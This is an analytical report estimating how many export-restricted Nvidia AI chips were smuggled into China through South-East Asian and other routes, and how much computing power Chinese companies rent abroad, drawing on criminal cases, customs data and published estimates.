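C4ADS found 50 shipments going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, which are the main evidence for the Indian route. Their total value was $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 400 chips at the per-chip price of an eight-chip H100 server. C4ADS counted a shipment only if its records explicitly mentioned the chips, so it was more likely to find routes through countries whose shipment records researchers can search. The shipments are good evidence that the routes existed, but they don't reliably show which one was largest.

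The evidence for Vietnam is older. In August 2024, C4ADS and The New York Times identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to have imported servers with restricted chips from Taiwan. It then sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing, but the records do not establish that these were the same machines.

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s through Vietnam and Malaysia, worth $642,060. They include 24 A100s that left Vietnam for a Hong Kong company in 2024. Those 24 chips together had less computing power than eight H100s. Some of the six shipments may be among the 50 that C4ADS counted, since both groups searched trade records from the same period.

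Unlike Malaysia, Vietnam has been subject to the US licence requirement since October 2023. If the records describe the goods correctly, the requirement did not close the route. Total exports of computer hardware do not show whether it reduced the trade. De Soyres and colleagues found that Vietnam's exports under the three computer codes grew in early 2025 to both the United States and other markets, but most of this growth probably had nothing to do with diversion, because Vietnam makes and assembles electronics.

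Hong Kong is mostly the last stop before mainland China, but US rules also prohibit shipping restricted chips to Hong Kong without a licence.

The best-documented case involves Hao Global, an American company. In October 2024 it bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million after telling Lenovo that the user was in the United States, according to The Wire China. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, and the goods travelled through Singapore and Hong Kong. A baseboard holds up to eight GPUs, so the purchase included at most 480. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in the whole case and cites a plea deal as evidence that they reached China. A plea deal is stronger evidence than an indictment or an anonymous source, but the quantity is small compared with what is alleged in the Thai case.

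### Taiwan and Indonesia

Many AI servers ship from Taiwan, so a diverted server may start there rather than pass through on a detour. On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted eight people over sales of Supermicro servers with B300 chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The eight include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two at Supermicro's. The charges are breach of trust and forgery. As in Singapore, the case is based on what the defendants told the suppliers.

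Of the 130 servers in the case, 74 reached Chinese buyers and authorities seized the other 56. PBS reports that 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. If each server held eight chips, about 590 chips reached China.

Prosecutors say the data centre named in the order did not have enough electricity for 130 servers. Comparing a site's power supply with its purchases can therefore expose a false order, though the method is of little use for a whole country.

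In the same case, prosecutors say that one suspect, who remains at large, received more than $21.2 million from reselling the 74 servers, or about $286,000 for each. If most of that was profit, buyers in China paid a very large premium, which would fit the other signs of a continuing shortage there.

In Indonesia, documented remote use by a Chinese company involves more chips than documented smuggling. According to PC Gamer's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, an Indonesian telecommunications company bought 32 Nvidia racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for a Shanghai AI company to use. The racks stayed in Indonesia and the Shanghai company used them remotely, although PC Gamer says that the chips "made their way to China". The racks held almost six times as many chips as the 50 servers in the Taiwanese case.

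### Did tightening one route move trade to another?

Singapore charged its first suspects in February 2025, and Malaysia introduced export permits that July. If these measures moved the trade, shipments through other countries should have risen by more than they would have anyway. The share of the trade that moved would be

(rise on other routes − rise expected anyway) ÷ fall on the tightened route.

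Suppose smuggling through Malaysia fell from 100 servers a month to 60, while smuggling through its neighbours rose from 20 to 50. If the neighbours' trade would have grown by 10 anyway, the share of the lost Malaysian trade that moved to them would be (30 − 10) ÷ 40, or half, and the other half would have stopped. Without the correction for earlier growth, the estimated share that moved would be three-quarters.

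Nobody has published the monthly figures for this calculation. The dates of known cases can at least show which routes were already active.

| Route | Dated evidence | Active before Singapore's charges? | Active before Malaysia's permit rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Shipments in July and October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore to Hong Kong | Hao Global shipment in November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
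| Company in Thailand | Orders in 2024 and 2025; $510 million of servers to China in April–May 2025 | Probably | Yes |
| Taiwan | Press reports of Blackwell orders by May 2025 | Unclear | Probably |
| Taiwan through Indonesia | Planning from February 2025; exports planned for July | Unclear | Unclear |
| India | Shipments at some point in 2023–2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

The Taiwanese entry in the fourth row comes from WorldECR (2025), a trade-control publication. It cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Chinese buyers were ordering Blackwell chips through third parties in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan. At least some buyers were therefore using several countries at once before Malaysia's permit rule, instead of moving from one to the next.

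The dates in the Thai case are the strongest hint that Singapore's crackdown pushed the trade elsewhere. Half a billion dollars of servers reached China within three months of Singapore's first charges. But in April 2025 the United States also restricted the H20, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to seek smuggled chips, and the first B200s in the case began to ship that month. Either event could explain a surge even if nothing had changed in Singapore. The orders had also started in 2024, before the charges.

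The defendants allegedly started work on the resale scheme in February, five months before Malaysia's rule, so the rule does not appear to have prompted the scheme itself. The Indonesian shipments were planned for July 2025, and the defendants may have chosen Indonesia late in the process because Malaysia had become riskier, but the published account of the indictment gives no reason for the choice.

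US officials seem to have worried about Thailand early too. By July 2025 they were preparing to require licences for chip exports to both Malaysia and Thailand, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Any Thai trade that prompted those plans was therefore probably not a reaction to Malaysia's permit rule.

The timing of investigations also distorts the timeline of known cases. The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports* describes the 2026 detentions as Taiwan's first formal crackdown on chip smuggling. If Taiwanese prosecutors had started looking in 2024, they might have found older shipments, and a list of cases would then show a smaller increase in 2025.

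The dates fit several routes growing at the same time better than a complete move out of Singapore and Malaysia. The rack that later turned up in Shanghai shows that the Malaysian route stayed open after July 2025, so smugglers had less need to abandon it. Some trade probably did shift to other routes, but the amount is unknown.

The November 2026 rule may provide a cleaner test of whether smugglers can easily change countries, because it tightened requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the same day (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). If they can, China's server imports from other places should rise in 2027 as imports from those four countries fall. If they can't, the clearest sign may be a higher price for smuggled servers inside China.

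## How many restricted chips were smuggled into China?

Published estimates put the number of restricted chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central figure is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Criminal cases account for far less. In the best-established case, prosecutors believe that chips worth about $50 million, or fewer than 2,000 H100s, reached China. Allegations in other cases add tens of thousands of chips. The rest of the total comes mostly from press reports, one company's disputed inventory and assumptions about undiscovered smuggling.

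### What the criminal cases establish

The amounts prosecutors announce often combine purchases, failed attempts and completed shipments. The table separates them for the three cases with the clearest figures.

| Case | Bought or ordered | Allegedly reached China | Admitted or proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro co-founder, sales manager and broker | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million in specified shipments; "most" of the servers overall | The broker pleaded guilty; the co-founder denies the charges |
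| Hao Global | $160.8 million, including attempts | About $50 million | The owner and the company pleaded guilty |
| Earthmade Computer | One order of $7.6 million described in detail | More than $300 million | Nothing yet |

A South-East Asian company, reportedly OBON of Bangkok, paid $2.5 billion for Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the defendants hid the servers' departure by having a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes before sending them to China. When Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers, and they later reused some of them for a US government inspection.

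If 2,000 dummies each replaced an eight-chip server, 16,000 chips were missing, slightly more than the $510 million of specified shipments would have contained. However, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official who mentioned only "hundreds of servers". That is hard to reconcile with $510 million, because even 999 servers would have had to cost more than $510,000 each.

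Thailand's limited data-centre capacity supports the allegation that most of the servers left the country. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that $2.5 billion of servers would need over 100 megawatts of capacity, and the whole of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Sun's plea is strong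 evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China, since conspiracy is a crime regardless of the quantity.

The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the total at $160 million or more, but this includes attempted exports. Hsu paid only $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The US attorney said investigators had stopped roughly another $100 million worth from leaving the country (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025)).

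The headline figure is therefore about three times the amount that arrived. Epoch AI's count of 1,776 H100s is consistent with the smaller amount, at about $28,000 a chip.

Prosecutors arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, on 1 October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The 27 servers described in detail make up less than 3% of the more than $300 million in alleged smuggling. Payments account for more of it. Earthmade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At the price of those 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers with 8,500 H100s, but some of the servers held older A100s, so the true mix is uncertain.

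Two other US prosecutions give no clear count of the chips that reached China. In one, federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment in New Jersey in May 2025, where workers had been replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. In the other, prosecutors charged three people with seeking chips for China through Thailand (Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Nvidia says the three failed its checks and got no GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

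The three cases in the table total roughly 21,000 to 25,000 chips, counting only the specified Supermicro shipments. The total is at least 38,000 if more than half of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China.

### Epoch AI's list of diverted chips

Epoch AI's model starts with a list of twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025. The list includes chips that prosecutors say went to China and chips that may have gone missing, but leaves out attempts known to have failed.

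| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | 2% |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5% |
| **Total, as Epoch AI rounds it** | **157,000** | **282,000** | **100%** |

The estimate depends heavily on two unsettled cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power. Liaw still has to stand trial in the Supermicro case, and prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed.

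The Supermicro entry also looks somewhat high. Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into 80,000 chips at about $31,000 each, but the buyer was paying for complete servers. At $270,000 to $355,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy 56,000 to 74,000 chips.

Epoch AI adjusts the list in three steps:

1. It discounts individual cases. For Supermicro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips.
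2. It reduces the whole list for inaccurate reporting. The median assumption is that 80% of what remains is right, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%.
3. It divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. The median assumption is about 25%.

A rough version of the sum uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Supermicro entry is 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of Megaspeed's is 55,000, and the ten remaining cases add about 29,000, for a total of 190,000. Then

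190,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = 608,000.

Epoch AI replaces these fixed values with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random from its range many thousands of times. The median result is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is lower than the rough figure, probably because the simulation also discounts the smaller cases.

### How much depends on the detection rate

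The adjusted list comes to about 150,000 H100-equivalents before any correction for undiscovered smuggling. With that number held fixed, the total changes as follows:

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 15% | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Raising the assumed detection rate from 10% to 80% divides the estimate by eight on the same evidence. Small changes matter most when the rate is low. An increase from 10% to 15% lowers the estimate by half a million H100-equivalents, while one from 50% to 80% lowers it by only 110,000. So it matters little that Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

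Epoch AI bases its median of 25% partly on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes that person's earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the comparison with other crimes is loose. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn what they usually miss, and no similar sample exists for servers sold in South-East Asia.

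The detection rate also has to measure the share of *chips* found, which can differ greatly from the share of schemes found. Suppose one scheme smuggles 100,000 chips and nine others smuggle 2,000 each. If investigators find the large scheme and one small one, they have found 20% of the schemes but 86% of the chips. Dividing the 102,000 chips they found by 20% would give an estimate of 510,000, more than four times the true total of 118,000. Large schemes leave more invoices, need more warehouses and involve more people who might talk, so 25% may be too low for a list in which two large schemes account for most of the chips.

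On the other hand, new cases keep appearing. Earthmade's alleged trade was already large in 2024, yet the company isn't on Epoch AI's April 2026 list. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report on Chinese financing documents. According to the documents, the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an investigator who watched only the obvious buyers would have missed these servers.

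### Epoch AI's count of sellers

For its other estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Most of the evidence comes from reporters who contacted sellers. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, many of whom said they had dozens of chips each month. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. It spoke to 11, including one that described a single order for 2,000 chips.

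For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each handled 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so lopsided, the geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) is a better midpoint than the ordinary average. It gives about 75 sellers with 1,570 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that these sellers handle only about 82% of the trade, since some buyers arrange their own imports. Dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 chips.

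This estimate could be badly wrong. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI narrows the spread by assuming that some sellers do well while others do badly, so many of the errors cancel out. It also accounts for changes that affect every seller at once, such as a chip shortage.

Epoch AI's assumptions for 2025 are even broader, with 20 to 200 sellers. It also assumes a higher maximum for sales per seller from April to July, when the United States had blocked H20 sales to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, just over half of them B200s.

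One dealer may supply another, which Epoch AI's description doesn't address. If a dealer in Shenzhen sells 1,000 chips to a dealer in Beijing, who sells them to an AI company, each dealer can truthfully tell a reporter about the same 1,000 chips. Sellers may also advertise chips that they would have to find after receiving an order. Both problems would make the estimate too high.

The selling prices are another sign that China remained short of chips. One dealer on Epoch AI's list sold chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price for $103 million, a markup of 106%. Another sold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a markup of 28%.

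### From two estimates to 660,000

The estimate based on the count of sellers has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this estimate with the figure of 530,000 from the list of diverted chips. Epoch AI gives the list more weight because indictments contain specific quantities, but does not state the exact weights.

The combined median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the sellers' figure. A weighted average of the two medians that favoured 530,000 would be below their midpoint of 615,000. The combined median is higher because Epoch AI averages individual random draws instead of the two medians.

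An exaggerated example shows why this raises the result. Suppose each method considers 200,000, 500,000 and 2 million equally likely, so both have a median of 500,000. Pairing every value from one method with every value from the other gives nine possible averages, with a median of 1.1 million. The median rises because a high value pulls an average up much further than a low value pulls it down. Epoch AI's actual distributions are less extreme, so the effect on its estimate is smaller.

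Averaging also narrows the range, because the two methods rarely both produce extreme values. The narrower range is justified only if their errors are independent. But five of the twelve cases on the list of diverted chips also appear in the evidence about sellers, and both methods rely heavily on the same newspapers. The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow.

The amount of computing power smuggled into China depends on the type of chip as well as the number. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. Measured in H100-equivalents, the estimate triples from 159,000 to 480,000, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were from the newer Blackwell generation. If all the 2025 chips had been H100s, the two-year total would have been around 440,000 H100-equivalents.

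### Why three estimates are not three pieces of evidence

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% range for the longest period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not covered | Not covered | About 17,000–770,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

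The totals seem to agree fairly well, but the later estimates build on the earlier ones.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models smuggling by two kinds of company. Shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers and send them to China. Cloud companies that were set up as fronts order much larger quantities from server makers and re-export some of them. The evidence comes from six news outlets and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable.

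*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips from CNAS and counts each as an H100, on the grounds that smugglers would choose the best product. Epoch AI interprets the CNAS model as treating a third of them as weaker A100s, which would lower the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 initially gave a median of 240,000 smuggled chips. The estimate is very sensitive to new cases. After the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk raised its lower limit for the number smuggled, and the median rose by 30% to 312,000.

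Epoch AI uses CNAS's figures for the number of sellers and the sales per seller. All three groups draw on the same reports of deals worth $103 million and $120 million, either directly or through CNAS, and Epoch AI thanks the CNAS and ChinaTalk authors for their comments. If a dealer exaggerated to The New York Times in 2024, that could raise all three totals, so their agreement is only modest evidence that any of them is right.

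### Would the newer evidence raise the total?

The Information's unverified report of 240,000 smuggled chips appeared in November 2026, after Epoch AI published its estimate. Adding these chips to Epoch AI's list and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake, because Epoch AI's model already accounts for undiscovered smuggling.

If, after discounts and the removal of overlaps, the report added 100,000 H100-equivalents to the 150,000 on the adjusted list, the list would total 250,000. If the true total were 600,000 all along, the share discovered would rise from 25% to 42% and the estimate would not change. If the share discovered were still 25%, the estimate would rise to 1 million. How far to raise the estimate depends on how surprising the discovery is, and it isn't very surprising given how many undiscovered chips the estimate already included. The discovery would raise the lower end of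 the range more than the middle, because even if 80% of smuggling had been discovered, the total would be above 310,000.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked where AI chips went after production and produced a higher estimate, that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. It says the US Commerce Department has come to a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts include the rest of the server, at roughly 1.25 kilowatts per H100, they would power only 1.2 million H100s. SemiAnalysis may also have counted chips that arrived in 2026. Its figure supports the upper part of Epoch AI's range, but it's difficult to weigh without knowing what hardware and dates it covers.

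In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz gives a still larger number, which he attributes to Epoch AI, of two million chips entering China through deceptive schemes in 2024 and 2025. This is probably a mistake, because Epoch AI's April report estimates 466,000, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million.

Fernholz also describes an analysis by the researcher Will DePue, who found signs of training on Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is good evidence that Chinese companies used these chips, but they could have used them in data centres abroad.

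Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, which is more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what dealers told reporters. The gap represents at most 95,000 to 166,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip. Adding these to Epoch AI's total could count some chips twice, since servers from several of the cases on its list went through Malaysia.

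The gap can instead serve as a rough check on the detection rate. The Megaspeed, Aperia and Li Ming cases are all linked to Malaysia and total about 57,000 H100-equivalents after Epoch AI's discounts. A 25% detection rate would therefore imply nearly 230,000 for the Malaysian route. The gap is smaller, and at face value it implies that investigators had found between 34% and 60% of the trade. But it omits chips that smugglers hid from Chinese customs or took through Hong Kong, and counting those would lower the rate. The comparison favours a total somewhat below 660,000 but doesn't rule that figure out.

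### Nvidia's denial and the case for a lower number

Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness and are not treating it as a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Huang's statement concerns what Nvidia knew about its customers, so it could be true even if those customers, or the server makers' customers, smuggled hundreds of thousands of chips.

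Grunewald reports that Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in late 2025, then visited more warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Accepting this more specific denial would remove Megaspeed from the rough calculation for Epoch AI's list, lowering the total from 608,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000.

There are reasons to doubt this recount. Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, and two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The Supermicro case also shows that finding boxes in a warehouse proves little unless inspectors open the machines and check that they work.

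C4ADS found $13.4 million of documented shipments, but it searched only six months of government records and says the total almost certainly understates the trade.

A more defensible low estimate would be 135,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's 90% range. It is based on Nvidia's recount, Epoch AI's discounts for the other cases, and the assumption that investigators have already found most of the smuggling. The discounted list without Megaspeed comes to about 108,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate treats this as 60% to 80% of the total.

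A total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents still seems most likely. An estimate much below 100,000 would also require rejecting most of the Supermicro allegation, which has been harder to do since Sun's guilty plea. The case for more than a million depends mainly on assuming a very low detection rate or relying on unpublished details of SemiAnalysis's count.

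## How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Chinese companies probably rent at least as much computing power abroad as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Published estimates put the rented amount at roughly 670,000 to one million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for smuggling. The rental estimates rely heavily on press reports of contracts, and some of the chips in those contracts may never have arrived. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent restricted chips without breaking US law, but large arrangements now need a US licence.

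### Why customs data miss rented chips

Trade data count a server in Johor as a Malaysian import, even if only an engineer in Shenzhen uses it. Only data cross the Chinese border, and the rent has no HS code because it is a payment for a service. At best, the rent appears in Malaysia's balance of payments, in a total that covers many other computer services.

Comparing the exporter's and importer's trade records can't reveal computing rented abroad either, because both records are correct. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian server figures therefore includes no rented chips, and estimates of remote access have to come from contracts, company accounts and the size of data centres.

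### Renting, leasing and buying

A Chinese company can use restricted chips abroad in three main ways, and US law has treated them differently.

A cloud company owns servers and sells time on them to many customers. Renting from one was generally legal for Chinese companies because export rules cover goods, software and technology. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity sends its customer none of these, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same reasoning applied to data centres inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

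In some deals, a single Chinese customer leases most or all of a data centre or cluster, often for years, while a local company owns the servers. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance plans such an arrangement in Malaysia, where the cloud company Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and that Nvidia considers it legal.

A Chinese group can own servers abroad by buying them through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, BIS rules have required a licence for such a purchase anywhere outside the United States. A subsidiary that leases only an empty building with power and cooling, then installs its own servers, also counts as a buyer.

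In November 2026, BIS said that some leases of computing power fall under the same licence requirement as chip purchases. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Holland & Knight explains that, according to BIS, these words always covered a data centre in which such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. On that reading, suppliers of many dedicated clusters have needed a licence since 2023, and BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

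There are good reasons to doubt that companies could have known this. BIS had told the industry that its rules did not cover computing services. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, which would have been less necessary if BIS already had those powers. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. When BIS restated the requirement for Chinese-owned companies in May 2026, it did not mention remote users.

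Nvidia limited its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% of the services they offered, according to The Straits Times. That is just below the 50% line in BIS's reading, so Nvidia may have seen some risk in a Chinese majority. However, Nvidia's limit covers all of a partner's Chinese customers, while BIS's reading concerns a single main user.

### The dispute over subsidiaries

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips going to Chinese-owned subsidiaries into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system. A seller in Malaysia could reasonably wonder whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

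On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that its policy of non-enforcement had never applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they took delivery. The guidance therefore discouraged new purchases, but until further notice it allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had.

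A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had been in place since 2023. Export-control researcher Chris McGuire argued that BIS had to issue the guidance because it had not been enforcing the requirements (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some Trump administration officials feared that companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries (The Next Web, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*).

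Both sides can be partly right. The text of the requirement remained in place, so BIS has a good case that the purchases needed licences. But the requirement does little to reduce China's access if sellers believe nobody will enforce it.

The amount that subsidiaries bought is unknown. Tom's Hardware carries a claim of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. From May 2025 to April 2026, almost exactly the period of uncertainty, customers with Chinese headquarters accounted for $14.6 billion of Nvidia's revenue. At $35,000 each, 200,000 B200s would have cost

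200,000 × $35,000 = $7.0 billion,

or nearly half of that revenue, which also had to cover gaming chips, networking equipment and everything else. Purchases from Taiwanese server makers would be additional. The claim is therefore possible, but it needs better evidence than anyone has published.

### The known contracts

The table lists the arrangements with the clearest numbers. It converts B200s and similar Blackwell chips at 2.3 H100-equivalents each.

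| Chinese user | Supplier of the computing power | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, in Malaysia | 36,000 | 82,000 | Planned; in doubt since November 2026 |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, through Alibaba's subsidiary Apex | About 32,000 | 72,000 | Ordered; delivery unconfirmed |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 34,000 | Contract reported in December 2025 |
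| INF Tech, of Shanghai | An Indonesian telecommunications company | 2,300 | 5,200 | In use by November 2025 |

The total is about 193,000 H100-equivalents, but only INF Tech's small share was clearly in use. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 500 Blackwell systems that could cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani said at the time that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, or about 4% of that amount.

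The Alibaba entry is based on the internal contract approvals that Reuters reviewed and on the assumption that the 440 systems on order were racks of 72 chips. Other evidence is about how Alibaba and ByteDance used rented chips, not how many they had. Tan reports that both companies trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres.

Tencent's deal was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip. That is more than twice the price of a B200, so the contract probably covers several years of use. Long contracts seem to be common. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

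### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation starts with clusters dedicated to Chinese companies, mainly one that ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle have in Johor. It then adds ranges, based on tender documents and press reports, for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered arrangements.

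The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in estimates of smuggling, because there is no sample of all cloud contracts to check it against. ChinaTalk calls the Johor cluster the biggest variable in the calculation, and neither company has published a chip count that would resolve the uncertainty.

Working from the supply of chips, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, arrives at an upper limit of 9 million H100-equivalents:

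1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accounted for about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies with no cloud business leaves about 16 million.
3. Removing the computing power that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting out a remaining group of miscellaneous buyers reduces the total to about 9 million.

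This limit is all the computing power that was available for anyone to rent, so Chinese companies could have reached it only if no other customer in the world had used any. King's lower limit of 670,000 comes from reported rentals, and he thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

The lower limit of 670,000 and ChinaTalk's estimate are not independent, because both draw on the same journalism about the same few companies. King describes Chinese companies as renting, or being about to rent, capacity in Malaysia, so the reports may include planned clusters like Aolani's. If they do, the amount in use could be below 670,000. Undisclosed contracts with smaller cloud companies would raise it. ChinaTalk has heard many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking these smaller companies for capacity, but doesn't know how many of the companies agreed.

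On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, so rented chips increased their total by 57%. The think tank IFP estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A quarter of the total would add a third to the computing power inside China, which is less than ChinaTalk's 57%. IFP made these forecasts before the November 2026 rule, so they are now more useful as a guide to what the rule might prevent.

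### A ceiling for Malaysia

Electricity gives a separate check on these numbers. People in the industry told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If Chinese customers used their entire half for H100s, they would have

700,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = 500,000 H100s.

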